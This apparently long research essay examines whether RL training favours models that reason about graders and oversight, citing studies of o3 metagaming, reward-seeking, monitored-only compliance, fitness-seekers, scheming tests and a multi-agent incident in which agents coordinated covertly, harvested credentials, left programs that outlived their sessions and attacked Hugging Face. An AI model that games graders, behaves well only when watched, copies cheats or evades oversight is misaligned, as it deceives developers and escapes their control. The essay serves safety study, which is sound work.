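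Devbunova directly separated the effect of a prompt's format from that of its purpose. She trained a detector on the internal activity of a small Llama model, using standard test questions and ordinary chats. When another model rewrote real users' requests in an exam format, the detector classified 94.5% of them as tests. It missed every test prompt that was written conversationally. A second detector, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and caught all the conversational test prompts.

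The second result suggests that the network also represents purpose. But all the real requests came from one collection and all the test prompts from others, so the second detector may have learned to recognise the collections instead. When Nayan and colleagues asked 32 open models to classify the same kinds of prompt, the best scored 0.622. One Llama model scored 0.491, no better than guessing, though it had scored 0.644 on Needham's chats.

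A more decisive experiment would separately vary a model's capability, the cues that it is being tested, and what it has read about AI testing. Researchers could take real office tasks and build tests from similar tasks with the same formats and mix of topics. They could train pairs of models of equal general ability, removing text about AI testing from one model's training data in each pair. The tests would still need to contain some evidence of their purpose, since no model can distinguish two identical situations. A test might contain accounts that don't quite add up or colleagues who never reply.

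If awareness follows from general capability, more capable models should be better at spotting these tests, including models trained without text about AI testing. If it depends on familiar cues, accuracy without those cues should stay near chance at every level of capability. A third possibility is that models trained without the text would start behind and catch up as they became more capable, which would mean that human text speeds up the development of awareness but isn't necessary for it. Better test design could remove most of the problem only if awareness depends on familiar cues.

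## When does reward favour reasoning about graders and overseers?

A model can learn what graders are from pretraining text and still never reason about them while working on a task. RL makes such reasoning more common only if answers that contain it tend to score higher, and in many tasks they don't. If a model has to multiply 17 by 23 and a program checks whether the answer is 391, reasoning about the program doesn't help it score higher, because it can pass the check only by doing the multiplication.

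Suppose the task is to repair software and the grader is a set of automatic tests. The tests cover only part of what the user asked for, and one of them is wrong. A model that guesses what the tests check can focus on those parts, and can pass the faulty test by producing the wrong result it requires. Reasoning about the grader should increase reward under four conditions.

1. The grader's verdict sometimes departs from the stated task, or depends on something the task leaves open.
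2. Cues reveal that there is a grader and what kind it is.
3. The grader is predictable enough for the model to work out what it rewards.
4. The same reasoning helps in many tasks.

A made-up example shows how the first three combine. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1, and a model that simply follows instructions succeeds on every ordinary task but fails on the 10% of tasks where the grader rewards something else. A second model also reasons about the grader. It identifies half of these odd tasks and correctly guesses what the grader rewards in 80% of those, which raises its average reward per task by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. But it also mistakes some ordinary tasks for odd ones and fails 2% of ordinary tasks as a result, which lowers its average reward by 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. Its net gain is 0.022 per task. If only 1% of tasks were odd, the gain would be 0.004 and the loss almost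 0.020, so training would select against reasoning about the grader.

The fourth condition matters because a rare habit with an advantage as small as 0.022 spreads slowly unless practice in one environment strengthens it in others, as in the toy model in *Physics of RL*. The post also proposes a test of the toy model. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, use fine-tuning to make that reasoning less rare initially, and compare training in one environment with training in several.

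Animals that live with rivals face a similar calculation. Suppose a low-ranking monkey spots a fig near a dominant male. The male will take the fig if he notices it, so the monkey may do better to wait until he looks away. The monkey can see which way the male is facing, the male reacts in much the same way every day, and the same caution helps with mates and allies. According to the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, problems like this led to the evolution of larger brains, but comparisons between species give only mixed evidence for this.

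The dominant male also learns, so a trick that worked yesterday may fail today, and the low-ranking monkey may need to understand him better and better. A grader, by contrast, usually stays the same throughout a training run unless the developers find and fix a flaw. This makes it easier to predict than a rival, but it also means that a crude understanding of it may keep working for the whole run.

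Neither case necessarily requires a theory of what the other party wants. A monkey could follow the rule "don't reach for food while a bigger monkey is facing you" with no idea of what the bigger monkey sees. Similarly, a model's good scores or odd habits don't show that it is thinking about its grader.

### Metagaming in o3

The simplest evidence is what models write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of how o3's reasoning changed during part of its RL training for capabilities, before any safety training.

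The researchers looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. In one test, o3 had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone could see it doing so, and decided to obey.

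Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that reasons about a monitor is metagaming whether or not it believes it is being tested, and even if no monitor exists. The researchers found this broader category more useful because o3 often used words like "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably. As training went on, o3 also developed its own vocabulary, writing more about "watchers", a "scoreboard" and an "aggregator", and increasingly using these words to refer to something outside the task.

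Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. During training, the share of o3's answers on these tests in which it said that it might be taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training run included no alignment tasks, so the model had not practised on similar tests. On difficult engineering tasks, this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general rose on both kinds of test.

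In a test where o3 could falsify records, the share of its answers with metagaming rose steadily as training went on, while the length of its reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that the rise didn't happen just because o3 reasoned for longer and so had more chances to mention every subject.

Over the course of training, o3 wrote more about being evaluated when its prompt said that it was taking an evaluation and that a score *above* a certain threshold would block its deployment. The increase disappeared when the prompt instead said that a score *below* the same threshold would block deployment. Both prompts said that o3 was in an evaluation, so that information alone can't explain the increase. In the second version, a model can simply try its best, because answering the questions well also gets it deployed, whereas in the first version a good score blocks deployment. This matches the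 condition that reasoning about graders should help mainly when the verdict departs from the stated task.

The researchers saw very little successful cheating in the training environments over this period, although helping a model cheat is the most obvious way for such reasoning to earn reward. The reasoning may have earned reward in more ordinary ways, such as by helping o3 guess what a vague task required. It may also not have helped at all. If o3's more careful answers were rewarded and also happened to mention graders more often, metagaming could have spread through what Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

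More metagaming did not come with worse behaviour either. In a test where o3 could lie to a safety board about how much it sought power, its rate of lying fluctuated but ended close to where it began. The researchers also looked for signs that o3 had adopted a villainous character, as some models do after training on bad behaviour, and found none.

### After safety training, and in real use

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The effect differed greatly between tests.

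- On a coding task that was impossible to complete, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%.
- On the test where a high score would block deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.
- On the test involving records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

The last result may be a success, but the released model could also have learned to stop writing about graders while still taking them into account. The study's results don't show which explanation is correct.

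Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. People confirmed each case by reading it, and none showed that the model knew where it was deployed. These rates count only metagaming that the models put into words and that the automatic filter caught, and they come from different models, so they don't show how much o3 changed. Still, they are far below the 20% or 50% seen in the tests, which were full of the conflicts that seem to bring this reasoning out.

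### How to read the transcripts

Critics of the study doubt that there is a clear line between what is part of a task and what is outside it. People playing a tabletop game have all read the same rules, but a model has only the prompt. One person who asks for code may not want the model to think about grading, while another may plan to test the code and want the model to consider what the tests will require. If their prompts are nearly identical, the same reasoning is metagaming in the first case but sensible in the second. The model can tell which case it is in only by thinking about the person behind the prompt, which could also count as metagaming.

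One transcript illustrates the difficulty. o3 was shown an exam-style question and asked whether the question was part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. The model tried at length to remember where the question came from and what its writer had meant. A careful human might well react the same way to such a vague question.

This criticism is persuasive about borderline cases, but some other transcripts are much clearer. In the test involving records, for example, o3 speculated that the scoring might depend on whether its answer contained certain keywords. Vague prompts also can't explain the trend, because the prompts stayed the same while the model's reasoning about them changed.

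Current models are useful in ordinary conversations, so they can't be pursuing their grader's approval all the time. A model that did would search for hidden tests where there are none, and most people would find it exasperating. But models may behave differently when a task looks like a graded exercise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain kinds of situation. They suggest that the same model could think about graders in coding tasks like those it trained on, but simply try to please the user in a chat.

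Some apparent reward-seeking may also be habit. Suppose a model praises every question it gets, and keeps doing so after a user explains that the praise is annoying. If it were trying to please the user, it would stop. It is more likely repeating something that scored well in training. It is often impossible to tell from a transcript whether a model is repeating a habit or acting on a belief about its grader, but an experimenter can test this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

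### Teaching models what their grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from metagaming and reward hacking. A model is a reward-seeker if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also think about oversight and then ignore or defy it, which is metagaming without reward-seeking. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a score is computed, which a model might do without thinking about reward, for example by skipping difficult tests out of habit.

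To test this, the researchers had to give models new beliefs about graders. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented an invented preference as fact. They then trained the models to predict these documents, much as in pretraining. The documents described what graders or other parties preferred but never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the belief in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because models often treat such statements as tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users over the grader because that was what graders would reward.

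A model that learns that graders like a certain style of code, and then adopts it, may have assumed that users like it too. In an early trial, the team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. The model learned that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The team's solution was to set the grader against someone else.

1. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones.
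2. Another copy learns the opposite.
3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often each one uses double quotation marks.

If the copies use double quotation marks in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would show no gap, and one that followed the users' preference would show a negative gap. The code works equally well either way, so neither style has a practical advantage.

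Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, either a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to that model's training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader. The method also detected a change in a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points.

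They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of its RL run. They tested three style choices and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They fine-tuned two copies of each version for every combination, making 36 copies per version.

Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The gaps between those other parties changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clearest on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise, while the evidence was mixed on two others.

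In the promise task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the job. This time, one copy learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the job and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
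|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it read any documents as after it learned that the grader rewarded finishing, so those documents did not make it dishonest. But it became mostly honest when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership didn't. Its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

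These results are much better evidence than the transcripts, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader. The transcripts would have been a poor guide, since the early and late versions mentioned graders at almost the same rate, between 30% and 32% of the time, in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. But it isn't clear how far the result extends beyond o3, since vigji found no such growth in Olmo 3. Olmo may have known too little about graders, or its training may have rewarded thinking about them too rarely. We can't tell which from one negative result.

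Anthropic has also found some evidence that representing the grader helps a model earn reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easily exploited environments from others, and did so more as training went on. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, it earned less reward in training. Suppressing it might have disrupted other abilities too, but this is close to a direct measurement of the advantage in the made-up example at the start of this section.

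### Fitness-seekers

A model that follows its grader could be pursuing any of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines a fitness-seeker as any AI system whose goal is to be reinforced or selected, or something very close to that, and describes three main types.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants the highest total reward for the current attempt at a task. This is the usual idea of a reward-seeker.

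A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reward that follows its current action. Basic RL reinforces each action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, usually with later ones counting for less. Suppose an agent has earned 2 points, and its last action can either earn 5 more, for a total of 7, or earn 6 but cancel the earlier 2, for a total of 6. An agent that wanted the highest total would choose the first option, but a return-on-the-action seeker would choose the second, because its return is 6 rather than 5. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, as is common for language models, the two goals lead to the same choices, so training can't favour either.

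A *deployment influence seeker* wants its behaviour to persist in the model that people use, even if that means giving up reward now.

All three are plausible because each is a simple goal that applies in every training environment and leads directly to behaviour that training reinforces. A schemer, by contrast, behaves well in training only as a means to some further goal, so it has to work out that behaving well serves that goal. Redwood Research suggests that training might gradually remove this extra step because it never improves the result.

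Animals generally pursue food, safety and mates, which usually led to offspring in the past, rather than fitness itself. This is some reason to doubt that training will produce fitness-seekers, and *Fitness-Seekers* recognises that it could produce a similar mixture of motives instead. But selection can only spread a goal that already exists in some form, and the goal of fitness is much more likely to arise in a language model, which is trained on text about its own selection, than in an animal.

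A model's type would affect how easily developers could detect its motives. They could test a model by giving it real control over its own reward inside a sealed computer. If it believed the offer, a reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, revealing its motive. A deployment influence seeker should decline, because a model that grabs its own reward is less likely to be released. Redwood Research therefore warns that if developers keep removing the motives they can detect, they may be left with ones they can't.

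These are idealised types, and Redwood Research expects real models to be less clear-cut. The o3 experiments don't show which type, if any, o3 resembles. Under Højmark and colleagues' measure, a model counts as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or for some other purpose.

### Complying only when watched

In the o3 experiments, reward may have favoured attention to the grader. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, October 2026) examined a case in which reward gave no advantage to the behaviour it studied. The researchers gave an open model several traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce and that seem fairly harmless individually, including a strong commitment to helping people and an understanding of how oversight works. They did not show the model any examples of behaving well only when observed.

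The researchers then used RL in three settings where a company policy conflicted with the user's interests. In one, the policy required a sales assistant to recommend a more expensive plan than customers needed. The reward depended on the quality of the work and on compliance with the policy. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could find this out, so a model that always followed the policy would have earned the same reward as one that followed it only when monitored.

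Before RL, the model followed the policy more often when it was monitored, by an average of 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the setting. After RL, the gap was 43 to 95 points. Oversight also appeared as a reason in the model's written reasoning in at least 92% of the monitored cases where it complied after RL, up from between 2% and 26% before.

The model's starting motives probably explain this. Before RL, the sales assistant followed the policy in only about 10% of monitored conversations. In most of those, it reasoned that being caught could get it taken out of service and so unable to help future customers. RL made compliant answers more common, and that reasoning spread with them. Models without the implanted traits mostly complied because the policy told them to, a reason that applies whether or not anyone is watching. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*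 supports this explanation, since when two strategies are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more common tends to pull further ahead.

The comparison models support this explanation. In two of the three settings, models without the implanted traits showed no such gap after the same RL. In the sales setting, some of them showed a gap of up to 39 points, but they seemed to be learning to follow the policy everywhere and had not yet applied it to all their unmonitored customers.

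The result also varied between base models. It appeared in a small Qwen model, although in one of that model's runs most of the reasoning was about following the policy. In a larger Qwen model, the gap was 31 points before RL and about 25 after, so RL preserved the gap without widening it. The result did not appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models. Longer training shrank the gap in some runs as compliance spread to unmonitored cases. The behaviour transferred between the three settings, but RL did not make the model more deceptive in a separate test where an honest report would have led to its replacement.

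Mitrani Hadida and colleagues picked traits they expected to lead to this behaviour and worded the tasks to bring it out, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a model. It is better evidence that RL won't necessarily remove the tendency once a model has it, even when the reward works exactly as its designers intended.

### What reward can separate

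Reward can favour one way of thinking over another only where the two lead to different scores. Suppose one model does what its developers intend and another does whatever it thinks the grader will reward. Where the grader rewards what the developers intend, both models do equally well. Which way of thinking spreads then depends on how common each is at the start, how fast each improves and how well each transfers to new tasks.

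When a model has learned the wrong lesson, the usual remedy is to add training tasks where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail against reward-seeking. If the grader judges the new tasks correctly, a reward-seeker that predicts its judgements still gets full reward. If the grader judges them wrongly, the reward-seeker gets more reward than a model that follows its developers' intentions. Reward alone can therefore favour the model that follows its developers' intentions only when reasoning about the grader leads to mistakes or uses resources that training penalises.

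In the example at the start of this section, the model raised false alarms on 2% of ordinary tasks. At that rate, reasoning about the grader increases reward on average only if the grader departs from the stated task more than about 5% of the time. If a more perceptive model raises false alarms on only 0.2% of ordinary tasks, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. Graders accurate enough to discourage this reasoning in one generation of models could therefore encourage it in the next.

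## When does training favour long-range strategy?

A model can satisfy its grader without planning beyond the end of the task. Long-range strategy requires such planning, because the agent gives something up now for a position that will help it later. In Carlsmith's account, that position is one of power, which roughly means anything that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of aims, such as money, computing time or access to other people's accounts.

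### What strategic awareness adds

Strategic awareness goes beyond situational awareness because the agent also uses what it knows about influence to plan. For example, an agent with a week-long research task shows situational awareness if it knows that other teams' jobs can push its own off the machines. It also shows a little strategic awareness if it works out that booking machines on Monday will keep the task running on Thursday, and then books them.

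Carlsmith treats strategic planning as a matter of degree, with human understanding as the rough standard. Self-driving cars probably fall short because they plan routes and predict nearby traffic but don't model the wider world. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also falls short, unless it writes the plan to achieve something. But a planner needn't have long-term aims or plan all the time, and it could consist of many interacting systems that don't plan individually. A group of agents might therefore have a strategy that no single member has worked out.

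### Where reward gives credit

Imagine an agent that does one job a day on a shared computer for ten days. If it only does the work, it earns a reward of 10 each day, for a total of 100. If it also spends part of the first day securing a larger share of the computer, its reward falls to 8 that day but rises to 12 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 116.

Whether training favours this investment depends on the length of an episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. If all ten days form one episode, RL reinforces everything the agent did in the run that earned 116, including the first day's investment. If each day is a separate episode, the first day's reward is 8 instead of the usual 10, so RL makes the investment less likely. The investment leads to extra reward on later days, but that reward reinforces only what the agent did on those days, such as making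 good use of its larger share.

Even within a long episode, many RL methods give later rewards less weight. If each day counts for a fraction *γ* of the day before, the investment pays when

2(*γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*⁹) > 2

The left side is the weighted gain from the nine later days, and the right side is the first day's loss. When *γ* is 0.9, the gain is about 11. When *γ* is 0.5, it is just under 2, so the agent does slightly better by not investing.

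The example also shows that resources have to be scarce, because a larger share is worth nothing if the computer has capacity to spare. The agent also needs a lasting memory, or it may forget on the second day what it arranged on the first. Other agents can make the problem much harder. Rivals drive general ability, and those that respond to favours or threats also give an agent a reason to predict how its actions will change theirs.

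Natural selection acts on an animal's reproductive success over its whole life rather than day by day. A jay that spends the autumn hiding seeds may raise more chicks the following spring, and selection favours the hiding as much as if the benefit had been immediate.

### How longer plans could arise anyway

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many fitness-seekers will be short-sighted because their success in training depended only on fairly immediate results. They might also make poor allies, since a model that wants reward for its current episode would readily report another copy of itself if doing so earned reward.

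Planning that a model learns within an episode could carry over to longer periods. A model trained on jobs lasting several hours may learn to secure access early, keep notes and save part of its budget. If a company then gives it a memory that lasts for months, it could use the same habits to carry out plans over months, even though no reward depended on outcomes that far ahead. Pretraining text also contains many examples of plans that played out over decades.

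Redwood Research speculates about another route. One copy of a model already in use could take up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because a user has given it a very ambitious task, and then pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. With enough copies running, this might need to happen only once. Redwood Research cites as a precedent a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. This is an example of an odd trait, rather than a plan, spreading through text.

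A case from OpenAI's training is closer to long-range cooperation. OpenAI reported that on 12 May 2026, an agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note asking for it in a shared store of software. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. An agent that asked for help could earn more reward if the answer came before its episode ended, but agents usually had nothing to gain from answering.

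OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that unauthorised communication between agents began as generalisation from other training, in which agents learn to divide up a task and talk to each other. That would explain why agents answered questions as well as asking them. The communication became more common during a training run that contributed to one of the company's research models. RL may have reinforced it, but there may also have been more notes to find as the run went on, which could explain part of the rise without any change in the weights.

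### The July 2026 incident

That research model was mainly responsible for a much larger incident in July. To test its models' hacking skills, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code from a piece of software by using one particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

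The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

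The agents had already found another way to work out the codes, but they had read a paper about the test and believed the grader would also check how they got each code. They hoped to use private data held by Hugging Face to find out how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. These counts are rough, because an AI system sorted the motives and the investigators had little time to check its work.

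The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the codes, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

Some agents took risks that could benefit only other agents. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the grader handles that answer. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would send information about the grader to the message board after the agents themselves had stopped. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, sometimes under pressure from agents that wanted the results.

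An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this. But many of the volunteers had little budget left or believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they weren't giving up much. The agent that first proposed the reporting programs deleted its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

The group was also fairly well organised. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of another that was running out, then sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This part of the incident looks most like strategic awareness.

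However, the agents paid surprisingly little attention to people. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. An agent that understood its situation well would have seen that OpenAI's staff could shut everything down. The agents also planned only a few days ahead, and most of their plans were aimed at passing a test. They seem to have understood what control over computers could do for them much better than their dependence on the people running the test.

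The investigation has important limits. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents involved were running on that same model. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it in much the same way as the message board.

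### Behaviour that spreads without training

More than 90% of the agents active on the July board during the attack joined in, but this figure may overstate how easily the idea spreads among agents in general. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade.

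An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling what each agent sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this with programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

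Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations. An accepted cheat shows that the team tolerates cheating, and any cheat, accepted or not, shows how to pass a test that honest code can't.

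Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work carried a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after a planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, 20% still cheated despite a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

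In Vaid's experiments the weights stayed fixed, and the cheat spread because agents read about it. When RL rewards a cheat, by contrast, it changes the weights, and every later copy of the model becomes more likely to cheat, including copies that have never seen an example. Spread through reading can be very fast, since one example may be enough, but it can also disappear quickly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

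The two processes can feed each other, however. If a company trains its next model on the work of agents that copied a cheat, a habit that existed only in their shared record could end up in the model's weights. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour. A shared library can also preserve a cheat without any training. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to redefine the symbols in a mathematical problem so that the statement became trivially true, then saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The system stored every proof that its checker accepted, so agents that searched the stored proofs for good technique found fraudulent ones instead.

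Vaid's agents didn't need strategy or planning to copy a cheat, but the experiments show how one agent's plan could spread to many others that would never have thought of it. Models differ greatly in how readily they copy. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

### Tests of scheming

Hopman and colleagues found in 2026 that scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that developers or users don't share, was rare in unmodified frontier agents and depended heavily on the details of the setting. This is good evidence against the idea that any sufficiently capable agent will scheme whenever it gets the chance.

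The finding is compatible with the July incident. The agents there broke rules but hardly tried to deceive people, and they had impossible tasks, ran for a long time and worked alongside other agents. A behaviour that is rare in a single agent can also be likely to appear in a large group. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. A test of 500 agents would then have about a 5% chance of including one that does, while a run of 20,000 agents would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one message board, which the other agents would only have to find.

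*SchemeArena* (2026), a later set of tests, measures separately whether agents scheme of their own accord and whether they can scheme successfully with guidance. The distinction is useful because an agent that never schemes may lack either the inclination or the skill, and better models will probably have more of the skill. *SchemeArena* also compares what agents write in their reasoning with what they do. But its agents, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much older than those in the July incident. Their tools were also simulated by another language model, which gives an agent little chance to build lasting influence.

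### General competence or specific incentives?

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems to become strategically aware as they improve. Strategic awareness is useful for many tasks, training a strategic planner may be the easiest way to get a system that can do them, and the ability could develop as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. A system that predicts the world well enough to run a company can presumably also predict what it could do with more computing power. On this view, developers will end up with strategic systems whether or not their rewards favour strategy.

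Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require any strategy, and specialised systems may do much of the economy's work. Someone persuaded by these reasons would expect long-range strategy mainly where training or the task makes influence useful.

The best evidence for the first view is how much the July agents improvised. Two of them separately thought of a personal mailbox, and the group later began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Probably no one had rewarded these particular inventions. But mailboxes and signatures are familiar from human text, and OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in other settings, so general competence wasn't the only cause.

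Other observations favour specific incentives as the explanation. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with easier tasks may have finished before they found the board, but they also had less reason to look for it. This explanation is also supported by the rarity of scheming in ordinary tests and by Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats that other capable models copied readily.

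The evidence so far suggests that models get most of the skills that strategy requires from general competence and human text, and that incentives largely determine whether they use them. Episode length is therefore an important choice for developers. Redwood Research suggests rewarding AI systems based on long-term measurements, because a model whose work gets only a quick check may produce work that merely looks good. But long-term measurements would also let training reward an agent for gaining influence now and using it much later.

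## Was human-level intelligence hard for evolution to find?

Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human minds. Several writers have inferred that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec thought that intelligent animals should make us similarly confident about building intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument more formally. He reasoned that since evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, we can probably produce human-level AI before long.

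In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky to find human-level intelligence. In the scenario they call Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level minds, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In the scenario they call Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces a human-level mind.

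Whether human-level intelligence was easy or hard for evolution to find, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where observers exist. Ngo used the same point to argue that we can't tell from our own origin how many environments lead to general intelligence.

Bats use sonar, so it probably isn't absurdly difficult to evolve. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, considers this inference sensible, because we could easily have found ourselves on a planet where sonar never evolved. The same inference about intelligence is suspect, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence did evolve.

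### Two ways to reason about being an observer

How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom introduce it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates 10 people if it lands heads or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You are one of these people, and you know the setup. You then see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

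According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were randomly sampled from your reference class, the group of observers you might have been. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Your room number is therefore 100 times as likely under heads, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

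The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that you're in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by the same factor of 100, so the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to evolution. Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence evolves either on half of them (the easy hypothesis) or on only one (the hard hypothesis). You start out thinking these are equally likely. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA leaves the odds unchanged, because under both hypotheses every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis becomes 500,000 times as likely as the hard one, assuming each planet where intelligence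 evolves has the same number of observers.

### Objections to both assumptions

SSA's results depend on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the class.

SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which uses your place in the order of all human births instead of a room number. By the same reasoning, being fairly early favours the hypothesis that few humans will ever live, so humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Many people find it hard to believe that their place in the birth order could reveal this. Several philosophers have proposed SIA because it cancels the effect.

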